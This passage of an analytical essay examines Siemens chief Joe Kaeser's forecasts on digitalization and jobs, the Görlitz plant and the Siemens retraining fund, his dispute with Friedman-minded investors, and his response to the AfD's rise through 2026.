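Three weeks before the final deal, the heads of Siemens's plants and branches in Saxony published their own appeal, Siemens' *#wirsindmehr* (2018). They asked people in the state to respect one another, talk to each other and stand up for democracy. The appeal was in the spirit of Kaeser's statement on the election, but the deal probably mattered more to a worker worried about both the AfD and his job.

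### What the fund paid for

The future fund did come about, but no longer for the region around Görlitz. Under the May agreement, Siemens would provide up to €100 million over four years to retrain its own employees throughout Germany. That came to at most €25 million a year, on top of the roughly €500 million a year it already spent on training and education. Suppliers' staff in Görlitz and young people there who might once have joined the plant could expect nothing from it.

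Siemens opened the fund to project proposals from employees in February 2019 (Siemens, 2019). A committee with equal numbers of seats for management and the works council chose among the proposals. Siemens accepted only proposals to train groups, in areas connected with structural change. In December 2019, for example, it awarded €840,000 to its site in Rastatt, in south-western Germany, for further training (Siemens, 2019).

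Siemens paid out the money more slowly than planned. In its sustainability report for the 2023 financial year, it stated that it had extended the fund to 2026. It had approved just over €3 million for projects that financial year, about €11 million less than the year before. Many people might have needed new skills, so the slow pace suggests that workable training projects were hard to find.

### Görlitz since the agreement

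The plant passed to Siemens Energy in 2020, and more job cuts followed in 2021. WSWS's *IG Metall union agrees to cut 2,600 jobs at Siemens Energy* (2021) reports 124 job cuts in Görlitz.

Yet Görlitz still has about 650 employees, according to *Siemens Energy prepares for business spin off*, an August 2026 report in the trade magazine Hydrocarbon Engineering. If Siemens and Siemens Energy had carried out both rounds of cuts in full and hired nobody, fewer than 430 of the original 720 jobs would be left, so the plant must have hired people or cut fewer jobs than planned. The Leipzig plant, which Siemens first wanted to close and then to sell, still belongs to Siemens Energy and has about 200 employees, as many as in 2017.

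The market for large gas turbines has recovered as well. Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*, reports that customers now wait three years or more for delivery. Siemens had good reason to reduce capacity in 2017, since it could hardly have paid for idle factories for years in the hope of such a boom. But it had called the decline structural, and its agreement with the union referred to markets and jobs that would disappear for good. The recovery is a warning against giving up a trade and its skilled workers because of a forecast.

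The Görlitz plant now faces another change of owner. In August 2026 Siemens Energy began preparing to turn its industrial division, which includes the plant, into a separate company. The division has about 17,000 employees and a profit margin of 11.3 percent, according to H2 International's *Siemens Energy separates from industrial business*. Chief executive Christian Bruch argues that it has to compete for investment with parts of the group that are growing even faster. trend.at's *Siemens Energy erwägt Verkauf des Dampfturbinen-Geschäfts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the supervisory board, which Kaeser chairs, would discuss selling a majority stake. Siemens Energy wants to keep a significant minority stake, but the new owners would then decide whether the plant stays open.

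## 2018 to the present: what Kaeser asks of companies, and how his forecasts have fared

In January 2018, the month he promised not to let Görlitz down, Kaeser gave the fullest account of his argument in an essay for the World Economic Forum, *The world is changing. Here’s how companies must adapt*. He called the fourth industrial revolution the greatest transformation in human history and wrote that digitalization, if handled well, will benefit the nearly ten billion people alive in 2050. He warned that if people get it wrong, societies will split into winners and losers, unrest and anarchy will follow, and citizens will stop believing that governments can enforce the law and keep them safe.

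Kaeser did not explain why a divided society would end in anarchy. The losers in a democracy can also vote for higher taxes on the winners or give up on politics. He left out a future between his two extremes, in which most people gain and a minority lose a good deal. That future best fits his own practical question, which was how "as many citizens as possible" could share in benefits he had said could reach ten billion people.

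### Müller-Armack against Friedman

The first of Kaeser's four proposals was to demand more of business. He took as his model Alfred Müller-Armack, an economist who helped develop the social market economy, and thought the next step was to raise the standards of social responsibility and sustainability for companies. That shifts some responsibility from the state to companies. In post-war Germany the state has done most of the redistributing through taxes, pensions and unemployment insurance, and employers have had to pay their share. Kaeser did not say whether the law should also require the higher standards or whether each company should adopt them voluntarily.

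The difference matters because a company that spends heavily on its displaced workers out of conviction has higher costs than a rival that does not. If a law makes both pay, neither is put at a disadvantage, at least within one country.

Kaeser rejected a maxim he attributed to the American economist Milton Friedman, that the business of business is business. Friedman argued in 1970 that managers work for the owners, and that if they spend the owners' money on social causes, they are in effect levying a tax and deciding how to use it, although nobody elected them. Kaeser replied that companies should be judged by stakeholder value or, better still, by their value to society, rather than by shareholder value alone. He thought people rightly expected companies to protect the climate, help refugees and train workers, among other things.

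This does not quite answer Friedman. People may expect a company to help refugees, but it does not follow that its chief executive should decide how much of the owners' money to spend on them. Kaeser could make a better reply, which is that Friedman's division of labour needs a state that can look after the losers, and a global company can often move its money and factories out of a government's reach. If the state cannot look after the losers, telling companies to stick to profit leaves nobody responsible for them.

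Kaeser's benchmark is also hard to apply. His stakeholders include customers, shareholders, suppliers, employees, political leaders and society as a whole, and he gave no rule for choosing between them. A manager could have argued that either closing the Görlitz plant or keeping it was good for stakeholders. Profit is a narrower measure, but outsiders can check it. Kaeser has since recommended transparent sustainability goals as a company's "north star", according to his World Economic Forum profile, *Joe Kaeser*. Published goals would let outsiders check more than profit, but the company would still have to decide which goals take priority when two conflict.

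The second proposal was for government and business to revolutionize training together, because otherwise nobody would be able to fill the millions of new jobs. The third was to encourage innovation and the ability to adapt. Finally, Kaeser asked leaders to face hard questions, including whether people need a guaranteed basic income and whether governments should tax software and robots. He answered neither, although fourteen months earlier in Berlin he had called a kind of basic income completely unavoidable.

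His caution about the robot tax is easier to understand, because Siemens sells factory automation and the tax would have made its products more expensive to use. Such a tax could fund help for displaced workers, but it would also discourage firms from buying machines that raise productivity, and lawmakers would have to define what counts as a robot. He still deserves credit for raising the question.

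### From the middleman to the worker

Kaeser repeated in the essay that the internet cuts out the middleman, again referring to business models. In July 2018 he applied the idea to workers, more bluntly than in 2015, calling human beings the least efficient part of the value chain. When a firm that adds nothing closes, its owners can invest their remaining money elsewhere, but a worker has only one working life and still has to pay the rent.

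The description is also too sweeping. Roland Busch, who later succeeded Kaeser at Siemens, described the same factories more favourably. In *Industry is where the real potential of AI lies*, Busch (2019) wrote about mechanics and welders at the locomotive plant in Allach, near Munich, who work to a tenth of a millimetre. He also thought that only people could use data about a train to decide which part to replace. AI has since become much better at interpreting such data, so the welders may be the safer example of work that needs people.

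Kaeser's answer was retraining, on which he said Siemens spent €500 million a year. Busch gives a similar figure, more than half a billion euros, but for training as a whole. Kaeser said the company spent €7 billion a year on research and development, about fourteen times as much. Siemens had about 387,000 employees in 2019, so the €500 million comes to roughly €1,300 per person each year. That would pay for a useful course, but not for retraining a turbine fitter as a software engineer. Siemens may have spent far more on some people than on others, but the total doesn't show how much went to those whose jobs were about to go.

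### Burning cars

That same July, Kaeser gave reporters an image of the anarchy he had warned of in the essay. If German carmakers failed to manage the change to electric vehicles, he said, there would still be cars in the streets, but they would be burning. He thought Germany's success depended on this one industry. Sachgau (2018), in *Siemens CEO Warns of Dire Consequences If German Carmakers Fail*, quotes him as saying that the job cuts at Siemens "would look like a small story" beside the industry's failure. Siemens supplies carmakers with automation equipment, so it would have suffered too.

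The danger here comes from companies that change too slowly, whereas in Hamburg Kaeser had spoken of people frightened by change that was too fast. Both fears can be justified. A carmaker that misses the electric car may lose most of its workers, and one that builds it successfully will still need fewer people to make engines and gearboxes. But the first danger is a reason to spend money on new technology, and the second on the people who lose by it. Kaeser wanted companies to do both but said little about how to divide the money.

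### Silicon Valley and Siemensstadt

Kaeser used California as an example of a divided society. At a business conference in Toronto on 16 October 2018, he said that Silicon Valley was among the places with the most homeless people per head, and he blamed a "massive societal divide". *Siemens CEO Joe Kaeser* (Jenkins, 2018) reports that he called this divide the biggest challenge facing business leaders. Two weeks later in Berlin, according to *Siemens CEO* (2018) by the German news agency dpa, he said that the 60 kilometres between San Francisco and San José had the highest level of homelessness in the United States. This was a stronger claim than the one he made in Toronto, and neither report gives a count of homeless people.

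Even if the ranking is wrong, the contrast between billionaires and people without a home is real, but its connection to digitalization is harder to explain. Kaeser said in Berlin that many of the homeless could actually work, and that around Munich even people "who have a completely normal job" struggled to find reasonable housing. Software has not displaced people who still have normal jobs, so a more likely explanation is that the winners of digitalization bid up rents where builders do not add enough homes. This can make their neighbours worse off even if nobody loses a job, and retraining will not help much.

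Siemens planned a different approach at Siemensstadt, its old industrial site in Berlin, where it would build housing as well as research facilities. Unlike the other remedies, this one matched the problem Kaeser had described, because new homes near new, well-paid jobs can ease the pressure on rents if there are more homes than the incoming researchers need.

In Toronto, Kaeser had urged business leaders to act without waiting for governments. "Do politics help us? Absolutely not," he said. This was a marked change from January, when he had wanted government and business to improve training together. It is also hard to reconcile with Siemensstadt, since a company needs planning permission to build homes. He also said in Toronto that the internet divides the world into winners and losers "by nature". If so, companies can soften the division but can hardly prevent it by themselves.

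### The quarrel with investors

Investors had long admired Kaeser for cutting costs, but by November 2019 some were losing patience. He answered them in an interview with the *Financial Times*, which BusinessDay reprinted. The German fund companies Deka and Union Investment opposed an extension of his contract. Vera Diehl, a portfolio manager at Union, said she kept hearing fantastic words such as technology, leadership and artificial intelligence, "but so far I haven't seen any outperformance".

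Kaeser pointed out that the share price had risen from about €75 to €105 since he took over in 2013. That gain of about 40 percent still left the price roughly where it had been three years earlier, and Diehl was asking whether Siemens had beaten the index. Kaeser thought the shares should be at €130. He attributed the gap partly to investors valuing a conglomerate at less than the sum of its businesses, and he expected the planned spin-off of the energy business to help. Some investors supported him, including Marcus Poppe of the asset manager DWS, who called his strategic decisions correct and brave.

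Diehl wanted higher returns and fewer excuses about the world economy. The quarrel shows that Kaeser's social commitments earned him little credit with an investor who was disappointed in the results. But she did not accuse him of spending too much on society, so it does not show that those commitments cost shareholders anything.

His defence went beyond the share price. He said investors were "rightfully" attached to Friedman's priorities because that was how the financial industry worked, but he could not complete the transformation of Siemens on those terms. Pushing shareholder value even higher, he argued, would only make rich people richer. "We'll have burning cars on the street and not self-driving cars," he said. He had used the same image in 2018, but he now blamed the pursuit of profit instead of slow carmakers.

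The first of these two arguments is that a company that needs its workers' cooperation to change will eventually lose money if it treats them badly. Siemens had some experience of this, since it had to revise its plan for Görlitz after months of protest. Friedman could have accepted this argument, because it justifies decency as a route to profit. The second argument, about burning cars, is less convenient for owners, because no single company can prevent unrest and each would benefit if the others paid to prevent it. A shareholder could fully share Kaeser's fear and still ask why Siemens should pay. Taxes or laws that bind every company would solve this problem, but Kaeser had told his audience in Toronto not to expect help from politics.

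He also conceded that he had to outdo every competitor in his industry before he could do "all that good stuff". His World Economic Forum profile includes the same condition, that companies must serve society but can do so only from a position of strength. This is reasonable up to a point, since a bankrupt company can't train anyone. But there is nearly always a competitor with better margins. By 2019, Honeywell and Schneider Electric had had better margins than Siemens for several years, so on a strict reading, Siemens would have had to wait before doing any good.

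Kaeser rejected investors' calls to restructure faster and cut more jobs, although Siemens had recently announced almost 12,000 cuts. He also said that Siemens could spend its research money in America, China or India, but had a responsibility to bring the winners and losers of the digital age together. Governments could take this as a pledge or as a reminder that Siemens could move its research spending elsewhere.

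Johanna Mair, a professor at the Hertie School in Berlin, had raised a different doubt in the summer of 2019. She told DW that she appreciated chief executives who make their beliefs public, but saw a risk in doing so "only sporadically and opportunistically". Kaeser had criticized Donald Trump and praised a ship's captain who rescued migrants. He had also visited Vladimir Putin after Russia annexed Crimea, and when discussing Siemens's work in Saudi Arabia he mentioned business worth up to $30 billion by 2030. He admitted that balancing "values, interests and timing" was not always easy. Daniela Bergdolt, who represents private investors, thought shareholders preferred a company whose leaders speak out about serious grievances. Mair's point matters more for the losers of digitalization, who have little reason to rely on a promise of inclusion if they suspect it will last only until a large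 contract is at stake.

### Hundreds of thousands of jobs

Kaeser made his most testable forecast in the *Financial Times* interview. He said that in five or ten years, when the internet had finally reached industry, hundreds of thousands of jobs would disappear because the value chain would become more efficient. That puts the losses between 2024 and 2029. He seems to have meant jobs in Germany, since he had just been talking about the country's future.

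The forecast implies faster change than robots had brought. Dauth and colleagues first estimated that robots had cost Germany about 275,000 factory jobs in twenty years, or some 14,000 a year. If "hundreds of thousands" means only 200,000, the forecast implies a loss of 20,000 jobs a year over ten years, or 40,000 a year over five. That total of 200,000 is still far below the 1.5 million lost jobs in the simulation Weber describes.

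A fall in industrial employment would not by itself prove Kaeser right, because he named a cause as well as a number. Manufacturers also cut jobs when orders fall, energy becomes expensive or foreign rivals take their customers. Electric cars need less labour for engines and gearboxes, regardless of how much software the factory uses. Some losses are only changes of employer. Siemens' workforce in Germany fell from 115,000 in 2017 to around 88,000 in early 2024, according to Revill, in *Siemens CEO hits out against extremism in Germany*, but Siemens Energy became a separate company during that time and took its staff with it.

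Stable employment would not prove him wrong either, because he was speaking of jobs companies would cut and had always expected new ones to appear. A fair test would compare similar factories or districts that digitalized at different speeds, as Dauth and colleagues did for robots. It would have to count not only the workers companies dismiss but also the apprentices they no longer hire.

### The AfD's rise and the appeal to the government

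The political part of Kaeser's warning looks stronger than it did in 2017, when the AfD won 13 percent of the national vote. On 6 September 2026 the party took well over 40 percent in the state of Saxony-Anhalt (DW, *Saxony-Anhalt*, 2026). A state election in the party's eastern stronghold is not directly comparable with a national one, and the result alone does not show how much digitalization contributed. But Kaeser was right that the party's success in 2017 was more than a passing protest.

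He has attacked the AfD's ideas while trying not to dismiss its voters. In January 2024, after a report that right-wing radicals had met and discussed deporting citizens of foreign origin, he warned of a resurgence of right-wing extremism and called mass deportation "absolutely disgusting". The AfD replied that the proposal was not party policy. The following month Busch, by then chief executive of Siemens, told shareholders that extremism of any kind hurt the country.

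In a spring 2026 interview with the Berlin newspaper *Tagesspiegel*, Kaeser criticized the "firewall", other parties' refusal to work with the AfD. osna.fm's *Ex-Siemens CEO Joe Kaeser Suggests Minority Government as Best Path for Germany* summarizes the interview. He disliked the German word, *Brandmauer*, because its two halves reminded him of the pogrom of November 1938 and the Berlin Wall. More seriously, he thought it a dangerous error to suggest that a quarter of voters do not belong. He had admitted in 2017 that the elites had dismissed these people. Still, refusing to govern with a party does not exclude its voters from society, and the party keeps its seats and votes in parliament.

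Kaeser advised Chancellor Friedrich Merz to form a minority government if his coalition could not carry out structural reforms. He saw this as a last chance before the AfD could win a national majority. A minority government has to find votes for each law separately, so it would soon have to decide whether to accept the AfD's.

After the election in Saxony-Anhalt, Kaeser told *Welt am Sonntag* that people had voted on how the so-called centre treated them, not on policy. In *Kaeser gegen Müller*, Jendrischik (2026) quotes him as saying that the AfD was still completely the wrong party, because anyone who seriously wants to abolish the euro and leave the EU is no problem-solver. A new German mark would rise in value and make exports less competitive. Interia Biznes' *AfD chce wyjścia z UE. Były szef Siemensa ostrzega* reports that he called such an exit a catastrophe.

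He wanted the government to give people a reason to get up in the morning and do their best at work. He thought it should talk less about pension and welfare levels, and more about how to train every young person for industries with a future. He proposed moving responsibility for labour from the social ministry to the economics ministry, which would also take charge of training. In 2017 he had been confident that young workers would be fine. His new concern for them fits the German evidence better, since factories that bought robots mostly hired fewer beginners. But better training would be slow to help voters who feel badly treated now, and it offers less to those near the end of their careers.

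His model was Agenda 2010, the reform programme of Gerhard Schröder's government, which he described as the last time Germany had a convincing story about its future. The choice is awkward for someone worried about the losers, because the reforms cut support for many of the long-term unemployed. Kaeser now wants the social safety net to be a last resort, not a substitute for sound labour policy. This position is similar to his complaint in Hamburg about people who call for the state, and very different from support for a basic income.

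Most of these demands are for the government to meet. Companies would struggle to act together anyway, as an interview with Theo Müller in the same issue of *Welt am Sonntag* showed. Müller built a dairy into a group worth billions and is a friend of the AfD's leader, Alice Weidel. He called the party's victory a stroke of luck and said he had congratulated her at once.
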